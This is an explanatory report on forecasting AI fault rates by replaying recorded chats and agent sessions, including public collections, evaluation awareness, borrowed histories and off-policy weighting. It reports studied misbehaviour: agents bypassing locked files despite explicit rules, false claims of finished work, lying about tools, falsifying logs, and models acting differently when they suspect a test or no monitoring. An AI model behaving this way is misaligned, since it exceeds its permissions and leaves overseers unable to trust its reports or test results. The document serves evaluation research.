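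Old records contain a few requests for things the product couldn't do. If someone once asked the old assistant to email the choir members, a replay could give the candidate an email tool and test how it handles the request. But people stop making such requests once they learn that the assistant can't fulfill them. The record also doesn't show what would have happened after the email was sent, such as a choir member replying angrily to a reminder meant for someone else.

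Calculator hacking was a new behavior, but old prefixes could bring it out when GPT-5.1 answered them, because ChatGPT already had a browser and people were already asking questions that needed arithmetic. Oversampling doesn't help with a step change in what a model can do, because the old records contain nothing relevant to oversample. Williams and colleagues recommend other kinds of testing for such changes.

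### What outsiders can learn from WildChat

Only the developer has recent private conversations. To see how well outsiders could do without them, Williams and colleagues replayed the public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's creators collected these by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data.

The researchers picked 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. Forecasts from WildChat had an average multiplicative error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

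Some of the gap may come from the sampling method. The WildChat replay took the last reply of each conversation, so long and short conversations counted equally, whereas long conversations counted more in the private sample. Some WildChat conversations also contain almost nothing to test. Sheahan and Carroll, who ran a companion study with five OpenAI models and 19 faults, found that the user only said hello in 3% of the conversations.

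In the companion study, 95% of the forecasts were within about 11× of the real rate in either direction. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models on each fault by real rate and by WildChat rate. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Replaying WildChat conversations did produce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations are older than the fault.

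The weakest forecasts were for six faults that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agents, including calculator hacking, lying about tools and false claims of finished work. They report that the errors on these were about 37 times larger than on the rest. That is hard to reconcile with the study's average error of 3.6× over all eight deception and similar faults, which include these six. The two averages must have been calculated differently, and a few very large errors probably explain the 37. The forecasts for these six faults were also significantly worse on a separate score designed for rare events, so the weakness is real even if its size is uncertain.

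The result makes sense because WildChat's users were chatting with models that had few or no tools. The comparison may understate the problem, because Sheahan and Carroll compared WildChat with ChatGPT, where agent work is much less common than in Codex.

Hiding the model's reasoning from the grader caused only a modest loss in the comparison described earlier. The companion study found much the same: the average error on deception and similar faults rose from 3.6× to 4.0×. However, the error roughly tripled for one of these faults, concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a doubtful answer as certain.

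OpenAI's figures still overstate what an outsider would achieve. Sheahan and Carroll ran the WildChat conversations through the same safety systems that protect ChatGPT's users. An outsider who sends the conversations through the API tests the model without the full set of those systems, and the fault rates could differ for that reason alone.

### Fifteen models ranked on the same conversations

Public records let researchers compare models from different companies, which private records don't allow because companies can't share their users' conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies. They asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each final reply contained any behaviour it considered misaligned, without giving it a list of faults. Each model's score was the share of its replies judged to contain such behaviour.

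Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting order with scores from Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one model invents a scenario and holds a conversation with the model under test, and another model grades the result. The scenarios test for serious misbehaviour such as deception and resisting human oversight. Eleven models had scores from both methods, though Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the model names from release dates on a published chart. The two methods put 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

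That is surprising, since one method uses short chats from years ago and the other invents dramatic scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. The first is that ordinary chats reveal a broad tendency toward safe behaviour that carries over to serious situations. If so, outsiders could learn a lot about serious risks from cheap, harmless conversations.

The second, more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as giving in to bad requests or making things up, even though its scenarios target rare and serious ones. Both methods would then measure general quality, and their agreement would be weak evidence about catastrophic behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

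Part of the agreement may also be due to time, because scores followed a similar trend across releases under both methods. Two tests with nothing else in common could therefore rank models in much the same order. A better test of the first explanation would compare WildChat scores with Petri's scores for serious misbehaviour alone, among models released at about the same time.

Another concern is that an OpenAI model graded OpenAI's models alongside their competitors. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. This shows that the ranking is stable, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the two judges may both prefer the company's own style.

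### Newer public conversations

WildChat has grown since the version OpenAI tested. According to *WildChat 4.8M Full*, the description page of the extended collection, it now has 4,743,336 conversations and runs to the end of July 2025. More than half are with GPT-4o, and 122,921 are with OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. The newest conversations predate GPT-5, and no one seems to have published a comparison of the extended collection with private fault rates.

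The collection's creators recommend a version without harmful content for most purposes, but that version would be a poor basis for forecasting hateful or violent replies because the filter removes the conversations most likely to lead to them. Even the full version omits every conversation flagged for sexual content involving minors, so nobody can use it to reliably forecast replies with such content.

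A larger collection doesn't always include newer users. *WildChat-50m* adds replies from more than 50 freely available models to the existing WildChat conversations. These replies are useful for training and comparing models, but replaying a conversation discards the final reply and requires new questions from people.

### Public records of agent sessions

Public agent sessions could fill the gap that WildChat leaves. The collections differ mainly in how sessions get into them.

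*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, from more than 700 public projects. The developers installed a logging tool and published the logs themselves. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and Baumann and colleagues describe the developers as early adopters who may not resemble other users.

The tool attaches its logs to saved code changes, so abandoned sessions may never reach the collection. A language model graded the collected sessions, giving them an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if missing abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and scored zero, the true average would be 58.6. If such sessions are missing, replays would start too often from work that was going well.

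*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that developers exported with another tool, SpecStory. The sessions run from September 2024 to April 2026 and cover 1,639 projects.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) avoids the bias toward success by collecting sessions that GitHub, the main site for sharing code, displays publicly, including those that failed. It has 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular projects. But nearly all of them come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot, and a quarter don't record which model was running. The session records also often lack the project's instruction file or the comment that started the work. These may be somewhere in the log but can be hard to extract, and without them a replay puts the candidate in a different situation from the one the original agent faced.

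Both collections come from public code, so they leave out companies' private systems. Records from inside companies exist, but outsiders can't replay them. Richards and colleagues note that Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million Copilot conversations and published only summary figures. Another group released sessions from 43 developers but removed the prompts and the agents' output, so testers can't cut a session partway and have a model continue it.

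### What these agent records have shown so far

Researchers have not compared the public agent sessions with a developer's real fault rates, as they did with WildChat, but they have checked the sessions in other ways.

For *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) drew 100 SWE-chat sessions and had three newer models continue them. They took at most four sessions per project, because a purely random draw would have taken about 31 from one project. Another model played the user and the tools, and steered each session toward a situation where, for example, a file the agent needed to change was locked.

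A judge model compared some of these sessions with other real ones. It picked the continued session as more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios that a model invented from scratch. The comparison covered only ten original sessions, so it supports the method but does not show how realistic the continuations are in general.

The three agents got around the locked file in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. After Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against it to the project's instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still did it in 13 sessions. That is consistent with Moonshot's warning that the model can be too eager. Outsiders can find real differences between models this way without private data. But the test doesn't measure how often models get around such locks in ordinary use,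 because Lim and Neo created the opportunity on purpose and nobody outside the companies knows how often it arises.

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) reran recorded sessions from the beginning with new agents. They kept 65 of the 109 sessions in an earlier test set and added 24 from SWE-chat. Each session had to show what the user wanted, include at least one objection to something the agent did, and involve work the new agent could redo without outside resources such as web pages. These conditions are reasonable for a working replay, but they exclude sessions where the user never objected and sessions where the agent acts on the outside world.

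When they ranked five models, they dropped seven more sessions in which at least one agent ran out of time. The resulting order was closer to a ranking based on real users' sessions on a service called Agent Arena than to the other published rankings they compared. This is thin evidence, because five models make only ten pairs to put in order. The more useful finding is that the best model changed with the kind of session. A model that did best with users who gave full details at the start did not necessarily do best with users who raised requests as the work went on, so the choice of sessions partly determines which model ranks first.

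### What would help outside evaluators

Outsiders can replay conversations from public collections, but those collections don't include the real rates needed to check a forecast. Sheahan and Carroll therefore ask AI companies to compare their private data with open collections gathered with users' consent, and to publish how well the two match. Companies could do this without releasing any private conversations.

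Williams and colleagues want other companies to run this check too, partly because WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's older models and so may suit OpenAI's newer models better than those of its competitors. So far only OpenAI has published such a check. For agent sessions, where the public records are newest and faults can do the most harm, a company would need to run its graders on both the public sessions and its own, with the same model in both.

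## Whether models can tell a replay from real use

Even a replay of the right conversations can give misleading results if the candidate model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, a term that also covers a model's reasoning about whether it might be in a test.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes an experiment from a joint paper by the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed a model's remarks about a possible test from its reasoning, and fell when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. Neither change removed the effect completely, possibly because deleting a remark doesn't remove the suspicion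 behind it.

A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave worse if it infers that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. It may also guess wrongly what the testers want. If the candidate notices the test, a replay could therefore forecast too many faults or too few.

### Three measurements on GPT-5.2

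To see whether replays have this problem, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real ChatGPT conversations, its replays of its own conversations, and its attempts at traditional tests. They measured three different things.

For the first, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and classified it as real use or a test. This measures whether a model can tell the difference when asked. For the second, a monitor read the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while replying and looked for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

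For the third measure, another monitor looked for reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or watch the model. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) calls this "metagaming", after players who use knowledge from outside a game to choose their moves. This measure is broader than the second because the model need not consider whether it is in a test. For example, a model that obeys an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is reasoning about oversight, even if no monitor exists.

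| Source of the transcripts | Detector says "test" | Reasoning states awareness | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to get a good score) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (fixing software bugs) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
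| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question set) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

On every measure, replays are far closer to real use than to the tests for scheming and reward hacking. The monitors also rated, from 0 to 100, how much the model's reasoning about oversight affected its decisions. The average was 0.08 in real use and 0.05 in replays, compared with 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests. The averages for real use and replays are low mainly because such reasoning is so rare there.

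The replay rates are slightly lower than the real ones, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap in the two measures of reasoning. Stated awareness appeared in about 54 of 299,000 real replies and about 21 of 300,000 replayed ones. The replay must have differed in some way from ChatGPT, or from the way the researchers sampled it. The difference gives no sign that replaying a conversation makes the model more suspicious.

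The 26.8% figure for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one large test about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where GPT-5.2 stated awareness in 43.68% of transcripts. In 8 of the 15 scheming tests it never stated awareness, yet the detector classified at least 99.6% of the transcripts from each of those eight as tests. A model can evidently take a test without mentioning that it is one, even if it would recognise the test when asked.

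### What gave the tests away

The detector's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as the exam-style questions and "solution.py" requests mentioned earlier. The false alarms had similar causes. The detector labeled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, and Williams and colleagues found from an informal reading that these were largely people trying out what the model could do or asking for help with school assignments. In a sense, the detector was right about the first group, since a user who asks ChatGPT a riddle to see whether it can solve it is testing the model.

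These cues also explain why the replay and real rates are so close. They are mainly in the users' messages, which a replay keeps, so a detector that relies on those messages will classify a replayed homework question much as it classifies a real one. The result is good evidence that replays avoid the most obvious signs of a test, but the rates would probably have been just as close if the new reply or the replay software contained subtler signs.

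A more sensitive check would be to show a model the real and replayed replies to the same prefix and ask which is real. OpenAI has used this kind of comparison to judge how realistic simulated tool results are in agent sessions.

### Stronger detectors

GPT-5.2 was judging its own transcripts, and a different model might notice more. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to tell real transcripts from test transcripts. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three companies with several models, the newest did best. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 for GPT-4.1 to 0.83 for GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

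Scores also depended on how the question was worded. Li and colleagues chose the best set of questions for each model, which raised some scores by up to 0.08 over a fixed set. Testing a detector with only one wording may therefore underestimate its ability.

Real coding sessions also look much more like tests than ordinary chats do. When six models judged real coding conversations, about half of their answers were "test". The questions and models differed from OpenAI's, so this figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 5.38%, but it suggests that the low false-alarm rate is specific to chat. Because models so often mistake real coding sessions for tests, they could label replays "test" at the same rate even if the replays contained a few extra clues.

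### Histories that another model wrote

The measurements on GPT-5.2 used the model's own conversations. In an actual forecast, the candidate reads replies that an older model wrote, and those replies could help it recognize the replay.

Li and colleagues tested this by removing the last one, three, five or nine messages from real coding conversations and having each judge model write replacements before classifying the result. Before any replacement, the identity of the model that wrote the conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the judges' scores. The share was 11.31% with one message replaced and still 9.86% with nine. The differences between models came mainly from their writing styles. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the least test-like, although its users' requests looked the most test-like when the researchers removed its replies.

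The problem may be small for OpenAI, because the model that continues each conversation comes from the same family as the model that began it. An outsider who has a Claude model continue old ChatGPT conversations has more reason to worry. But this experiment measured how transcripts look to a judge, and a small shift in that judgement may not affect how the candidate replies.

The GPT-5.4 study includes a more direct check. One of the 20 faults it tracked was evaluation awareness, which a grader counted whenever the model's reasoning stated that it was in a test. Having GPT-5.4 continue GPT-5.2's conversations gave a forecast of 2.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The rate in real use was 2.2, down from 10.3 for GPT-5.2. The older model's replies do not seem to have made GPT-5.4 more suspicious, at least in its written reasoning, though rates this low are based on only a handful of cases.

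In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied the related question of whether a model notices that someone else wrote its earlier replies. In one experiment, they identified which of two harmless options a model consistently preferred, such as independent or blockbuster games, and inserted text in which the model argued for the other. When asked afterwards whether all the text was its own, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never raised a false alarm. It often returned to its usual preference without identifying the text as foreign.

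In longer agent sessions, recognition depended on incidental clues. Claude Opus 4.5 could pick out other models' work in coding sessions but performed close to chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Some models were more likely to claim a session as their own if it had succeeded. In one case, the test software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue, and removing them changed the results. Replaying records through software that differs from the real product could leave similar traces.

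When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue altered conversations, the models almost never remarked on the change unprompted, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. A model that notices a reply it didn't write may still not recognize a test, because some products let users switch models in the middle of a conversation.

### Suspicion that stays out of the reasoning

Two of OpenAI's three measures depend on what a model writes in its reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs that models recognize a test without saying so. Simple classifiers trained on the internal signals of six models separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. The models therefore contain information about the difference, but this alone doesn't show that they use it.

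Training can also change what a model writes without an obvious change in what it can recognise. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model stated awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests, but the model became no better at telling tests from real use when asked. After later training, in a test where the model could falsify logs to avoid a penalty, its reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and its misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Some of those thoughts were already hard to find, because the model had begun to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might judge it.

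The detector is useful here because it doesn't depend on what the model volunteers. Li and colleagues treat direct questioning as an upper limit because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested. It also assumes that the detector is a good proxy for the model that wrote the reply. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which builds tests of how agents respond to a shutdown partly from recorded sessions, warns that such scores describe how a transcript looks to an outside judge and do not establish what the acting model knew.

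### Agent sessions and invented endings

OpenAI's three measurements cover chats with one new reply. Longer tests require invented events after the first reply, and these can reveal that the session is a test. Lim and Neo had three newer models continue real coding sessions and scanned all 900 continuations for signs of suspicion. Five contained a remark suggesting that the model was unsure whether it was in a test, and none stated outright that it was. One of 100 untouched real sessions also contained such a remark.

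Two of the five remarks came from Kimi K3 in the scenario with a locked file. It raised the possibility that the lock was part of a test environment and said that an invented file identifier looked fake. Both clues were in material the tester's model made up after the cut. The low count is encouraging, but the comparison is weak because one case in 100 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 5%.

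The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* helps explain when such tests fail by separating suspicion caused by the environment, such as unconvincing tool results, from suspicion caused by the task. When the institute's software simulated ordinary coding tasks, the models could hardly tell the simulations from real sessions, and the best was right 62% of the time in side-by-side comparisons. When the tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models recognised the simulations much more often, frequently because the situation was so sensitive.

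The institute argues that suspicion caused by the task does not distort test results if the same tasks occur equally often in testing and in use, because the model would be just as suspicious in use. This is the best argument for replaying a representative sample. It fails if a tester picks only alarming sessions or steers ordinary ones toward temptations that rarely occur in use.

### If models learn that replays exist

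OpenAI has published its method, so later models may learn about it from their training data. Knowing the method wouldn't by itself let a model identify a replay. If a model knew that any conversation might be a replay but couldn't tell which ones were, it would have no reason to behave better only in replays.

The danger is that a model learns to recognize replays by specific signs. A system prompt might give a date months before events the model knows about, or the conversation might refer to the assistant by an older model's name. Hobbhahn describes a related problem in invented tests, where OpenAI's o4-mini would not accept that a successor with an unfamiliar name was real, so his team had to rewrite the scenario.

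Repeated testing could teach a model to tell replays from real use. If a developer turns recorded misbehaviour into tests and keeps adjusting the model until it passes, the model may learn to behave well only on conversations that resemble those tests. OpenAI says it has become significantly more cautious about this since it first described tests built from production traffic. Using fresh conversations for each release reduces the risk, provided the developer keeps them out of the training data. OpenAI has to exclude them deliberately because it replays conversations from users who let it train on their data.

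A model could also behave differently depending on whether it thinks anyone is watching, even if it never considers whether it is being tested. OpenAI gives the example of a model that works where rules restrict data storage and infers that its actions are less likely to be logged. Replays can't cover conversations that the developer doesn't keep or isn't allowed to use, and OpenAI's sample leaves out Temporary Chats. If a model could recognise those conversations and behaved worse in them, neither the replay nor OpenAI's check after release would reveal it.

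## When the user would have answered differently

Even if a candidate model never identifies a replay as a possible test, the replay can put it in a conversation it would not have had. In the spreadsheet example, the candidate takes over at turn 7, after six replies from the source model. The treasurer's later messages were also responses to the source model. The replay can differ from what would have happened in three places.

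The history before the cut may contain replies that the candidate would not have given, such as the monthly totals that the treasurer had to correct. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) call such a history "borrowed" in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*.

Just after the cut, her next recorded message, the complaint about a missing row, may answer a reply that the candidate never sent.

Later turns drift further from a real conversation. If the tester sends the complaint anyway, the candidate may apologise for a deletion that never happened and "restore" a row that is still there. The sheet then has a duplicate row and wrong totals, partly because of the test itself. Stopping after one reply, as OpenAI does, prevents this, but that reply still follows a conversation recorded with another model.

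### What a borrowed history does to the next reply

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on chatbots that play fictional characters. They took five real conversations of more than 20 rounds and kept every user message and plot event. They then rewrote the character's earlier replies, once in specific, lively language and once in generic, repetitive language. Four models each wrote the next reply at 20 points in every conversation, and a judge model scored the replies from 1 to 5.

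| Model | Score after the better history | Score after the worse history | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70 | 4.33 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.42 | 3.85 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.63 | 4.34 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.79 | 4.69 | 0.10 |

Replies to the better histories scored 0.21 higher on average than replies to the original histories, and replies to the worse ones scored 0.13 lower. But the researchers used one shared set of 100 reference replies for all four models, so these figures mix the effect of the history with differences between the models. The gaps in the last column are cleaner evidence of the history's effect.

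Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro after the better history and loses to it by only 0.01, effectively a tie, after the worse one. More importantly, the worse history lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score nearly six times as much as GPT-5.1's, so giving two models the same borrowed history does not make the comparison fair.

The judge also read the history, so its reaction to the history might have explained the difference in scores. To check, Zhu and colleagues swapped the histories shown to the judge and left the replies unchanged. Replies written after the better history scored 0.49 higher on average, whichever history the judge read. The same reply scored 0.16 lower when the judge saw it after the better history, apparently because the contrast was sharper. The history therefore affected scores mainly by changing what the models wrote, and the judge's reaction hid some of that effect.

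This experiment covered only five conversations and measured quality, not misbehaviour. The researchers also deliberately made the two histories differ, probably by more than the replies of successive models from one company do. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI's control, which replayed a model on its own conversations, gives a better idea of how much borrowed histories matter. Their effect is part of the prefix error, which was at most about 2.5×, but the control can't separate it from the effect of changes in what people ask.

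### Histories that help and histories that hurt

Testing a model on earlier replies it did not write can make a forecast too favourable or too harsh, depending on the kind of fault. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese-language test from the technology company Tencent, with 209 conversations of 12 to 76 turns. Every model receives the same earlier replies in two of the test's six kinds of task and writes its own in the other four.

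The researchers also tested models with fixed histories. The assistant's earlier replies helped models remember a detail the user had mentioned in passing, such as owning a cat. When figures changed repeatedly, models did better if they saw only the user's messages, because they tended to repeat outdated values from their own replies. For example, after several price changes, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a price the user had already replaced. In tasks where the model should wait for a condition before acting, the history made little difference.

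Either effect could appear in the treasurer's conversation. If the source model wrote "both Annas" in turn 5, that phrase may keep the candidate from deleting one of them, and the forecast will be too optimistic. If the source model wrote down a wrong total, the candidate may copy it, and the test will count an error that the candidate would not have made on its own.

These failures are common enough to matter. Ye and colleagues reviewed 1,354 faulty conversations with a large Chinese chatbot, from a pool they had already filtered for likely problems. In 47.5% of them, the fault was that the chatbot lost track of a long conversation in one of six ways.

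A model's earlier answers can also reinforce its mistakes. *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) describes a test of five small models that answer questions about images. When the models could see their earlier answers, the rate of claims that the image did not support rose by 11.7 percentage points, because the models repeated and extended those answers. In a replay, the candidate has none of its own earlier claims to build on.

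No fixed correction would solve this. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports experiments that neutralised models' earlier replies while keeping the history the same length. This changed the models' later behaviour by amounts that varied with the model and the task, and some of the earlier replies had been helpful.

A developer can at least measure how much depends on the borrowed replies. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) proposes giving a model the same final message with the full history, with only the user's earlier messages, and with no history. If the candidate asks about Anna Berg equally often in the first two conditions, the source model's replies probably made little difference to that choice. The paper reports no results for this proposal. Removing the replies also doesn't fully remove their influence, because the user's messages partly depend on them. For example, the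 treasurer's two corrections make no sense without the totals she was correcting.

### Keeping only the records that match

Researchers who build recommendation systems met a simpler form of this problem long before chatbots. A website records whether a visitor clicked on the story it showed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, describe how Yahoo used such records to test new ways of choosing the main story on its front page:

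1. For some visitors, the site picks the story at random and records the visitor's details, the story, and whether the visitor clicked.
2. The tester gives the new selection rule the same details and the same list of stories, and sees which one it picks.
3. If the rule picks the recorded story, the tester keeps the event. Otherwise the tester discards it.
4. The share of kept events with a click is the estimate of how the rule would do in live use.

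This works because the first step chose stories at random. With K stories to choose from, every event has a 1/K chance of surviving, whoever the visitor was and whichever story the rule prefers. The surviving events are therefore a fair sample of what the rule would have met in live use. Yahoo had about 40 million events, with about 20 stories to choose from at any moment, so roughly 2 million would survive for each rule.

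Over ten days in November 2009, Yahoo found that the estimated daily click rates were very close to those of a rule running on the real site. The team had sketched the method earlier in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010).

Even so, the visitors' own histories caused a problem. On the live site, the best story stayed up for a while, so people saw it repeatedly and probably became less likely to click on it. Visitors who got random stories mostly saw different ones. Li and colleagues dealt with this by counting consecutive views of the same story as one. That fix doesn't work for conversations, because nearly every message depends on the ones before it.

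To apply the method to conversations, a tester would keep a record only if the candidate's reply at every turn was equivalent, meaning that the user would have written the same next message after it. If each reply has an 80% chance of being equivalent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, so about 11% of ten-turn records are usable. The table gives the usable share for other values.

| Chance of an equivalent reply at each turn | 3 turns | 10 turns | 30 turns |
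|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |

Most chats are short enough for this to be tolerable, but long agent sessions nearly all drop out.

The surviving conversations are also unrepresentative, because the source model did not choose its replies at random. Suppose that when a request to delete something is ambiguous, the source model asks first in one third of cases and deletes at once in two thirds, while the candidate does the reverse. Both models ask in 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 of cases, and both delete in 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Half of the surviving conversations therefore show a model asking first, although the candidate would do so two thirds of the time.

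### Weighting the records instead

Statisticians correct this distortion with importance weights. The tester keeps every record and weights it by the candidate's probability of giving the recorded reply, divided by the source model's probability of giving it. In the example, a record in which the source model asked counts as (2/3) / (1/3) = 2 records, and one in which it deleted counts as (1/3) / (2/3) = ½. The weighted share of asking is then 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, which matches the candidate's actual rate.

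The same idea extends to whole conversations. Write u₁, u₂ and so on for the user's messages, a₁, a₂ and so on for the replies, hₜ for everything up to the user's message at turn t, and π for the probability that a model gives a particular reply. The probability of a recorded conversation is then

P(record) = P(u₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × P(u₂ | h₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × …

The user's probabilities are the same for both models, as long as the user responds only to the text. They cancel when the tester divides the candidate's version by the source model's, which leaves the weight

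w = [π_new(a₁ | h₁) / π_old(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π_new(a_T | h_T) / π_old(a_T | h_T)]

If R is 1 for a conversation that went wrong and 0 otherwise, the forecast for the candidate is the average of w × R over all the records. The method's main appeal is that the tester never has to guess what the treasurer would have said. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, because the records come from a different "policy", or way of choosing actions, than the one under test.

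The difficulty is that the weights multiply and soon become very uneven. The usual measure of this is the second moment, the average of the squared weight. In the example it is

1/3 × 2² + 2/3 × (½)² = 1.5 per turn

If all ten turns of a conversation contained such a choice, independent of the others, the second moment of the whole conversation's weight would be 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7. The effective number of records is the actual number divided by the second moment, so 1,000 recorded conversations would have an effective number of 1,000 / 57.7 ≈ 17.

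In these 1,000 records, the source model would most often have asked three times out of ten, and each record like that would count as one sixteenth of a conversation. About 20 records where it happened to ask seven or more times would carry over half the total weight, so a fault that occurred in two or three of them could determine the forecast.

Weighting also can't make up for missing records. If the source model never asked the treasurer before deleting, no record contains the treasurer's answer, so there is no record to weight.

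### Why free text is harder than news stories

Yahoo chose among 20 stories, but a model can write an almost unlimited number of replies. Li and colleagues warned that matching wastes most of the data when there are many options. With free text, it wastes practically all of it. Even if two models agreed on each word 90% of the time, which is a generous assumption, they would write the same 100-word reply only about once in 38,000 attempts (0.9¹⁰⁰).

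Importance weights have the same problem, because a reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. If the weight's second moment were only 1.01 per word, it would be about 20 for a 300-word reply, and 1,000 single replies would have an effective sample size of about 50. For reasoning models, a reply's probability is also a sum over all the reasoning that might have led to it, which nobody can compute exactly.

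One approach is to ignore the wording of the assistant's replies and consider only a few broad choices. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) considers only which tool a coaching assistant used and which style it adopted. The researchers estimated how likely the old assistant had been to make each choice, and their estimates were off by an average of about 16 percentage points for tools and 5 for style. They evaluated each turn separately and did not claim an unbiased estimate for long conversations. The method suits questions such as whether an assistant should ask before deleting something, but it can't show whether the assistant's question was rude or misleading, because that depends on the wording.

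*OTROPE* (2026) pairs old replies that have user feedback with similar new replies that have none, without using reply probabilities. It does this with optimal transport, which matches two collections so that the total difference between paired items is as small as possible. This helps only if similar replies would get similar feedback, which is doubtful when changing one number in a reply can lead a choir to lose a member.

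*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a third approach, which trains a model on the old records to imitate the agent's surroundings and lets the new agent act inside it. The researchers chose this because they found that averaging the old records gives a severely biased estimate when the old and new agents behave differently. The Yahoo team had invented matching to avoid this kind of simulator, whose errors were hard to judge, but developers have not found a good way to avoid one for free text.

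### Four ways to handle the next turn

In practice, a tester with a recorded conversation and a new reply has four main options. Each depends on an assumption about the user.

| What the tester does next | What has to be true | What goes wrong if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after one reply | The candidate's own conversations would have reached similar points, and the fault is visible in one reply | The forecast describes situations that the candidate would rarely meet, or misses slow faults |
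| Keep the recorded user messages | The user would have written the same thing to the candidate | The candidate answers complaints about things it did not do |
| Let a user simulator take over | The simulator reacts to the candidate as the real user would | The candidate looks better or worse because of invented reactions |
| Release the model to a few real users | Those users resemble the rest, and the possible harm is acceptable | People suffer the faults that the test was meant to find |

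Recorded messages are easy to reuse and contain real human language. After each new reply, a tester could have another model check whether the next recorded message still fits, and stop when it doesn't. This would work like the time limit on a simulated drive, but replays would run longest when the candidate behaved most like the source model. The treasurer's conversation would end at turn 7 if the candidate asked the sensible question.

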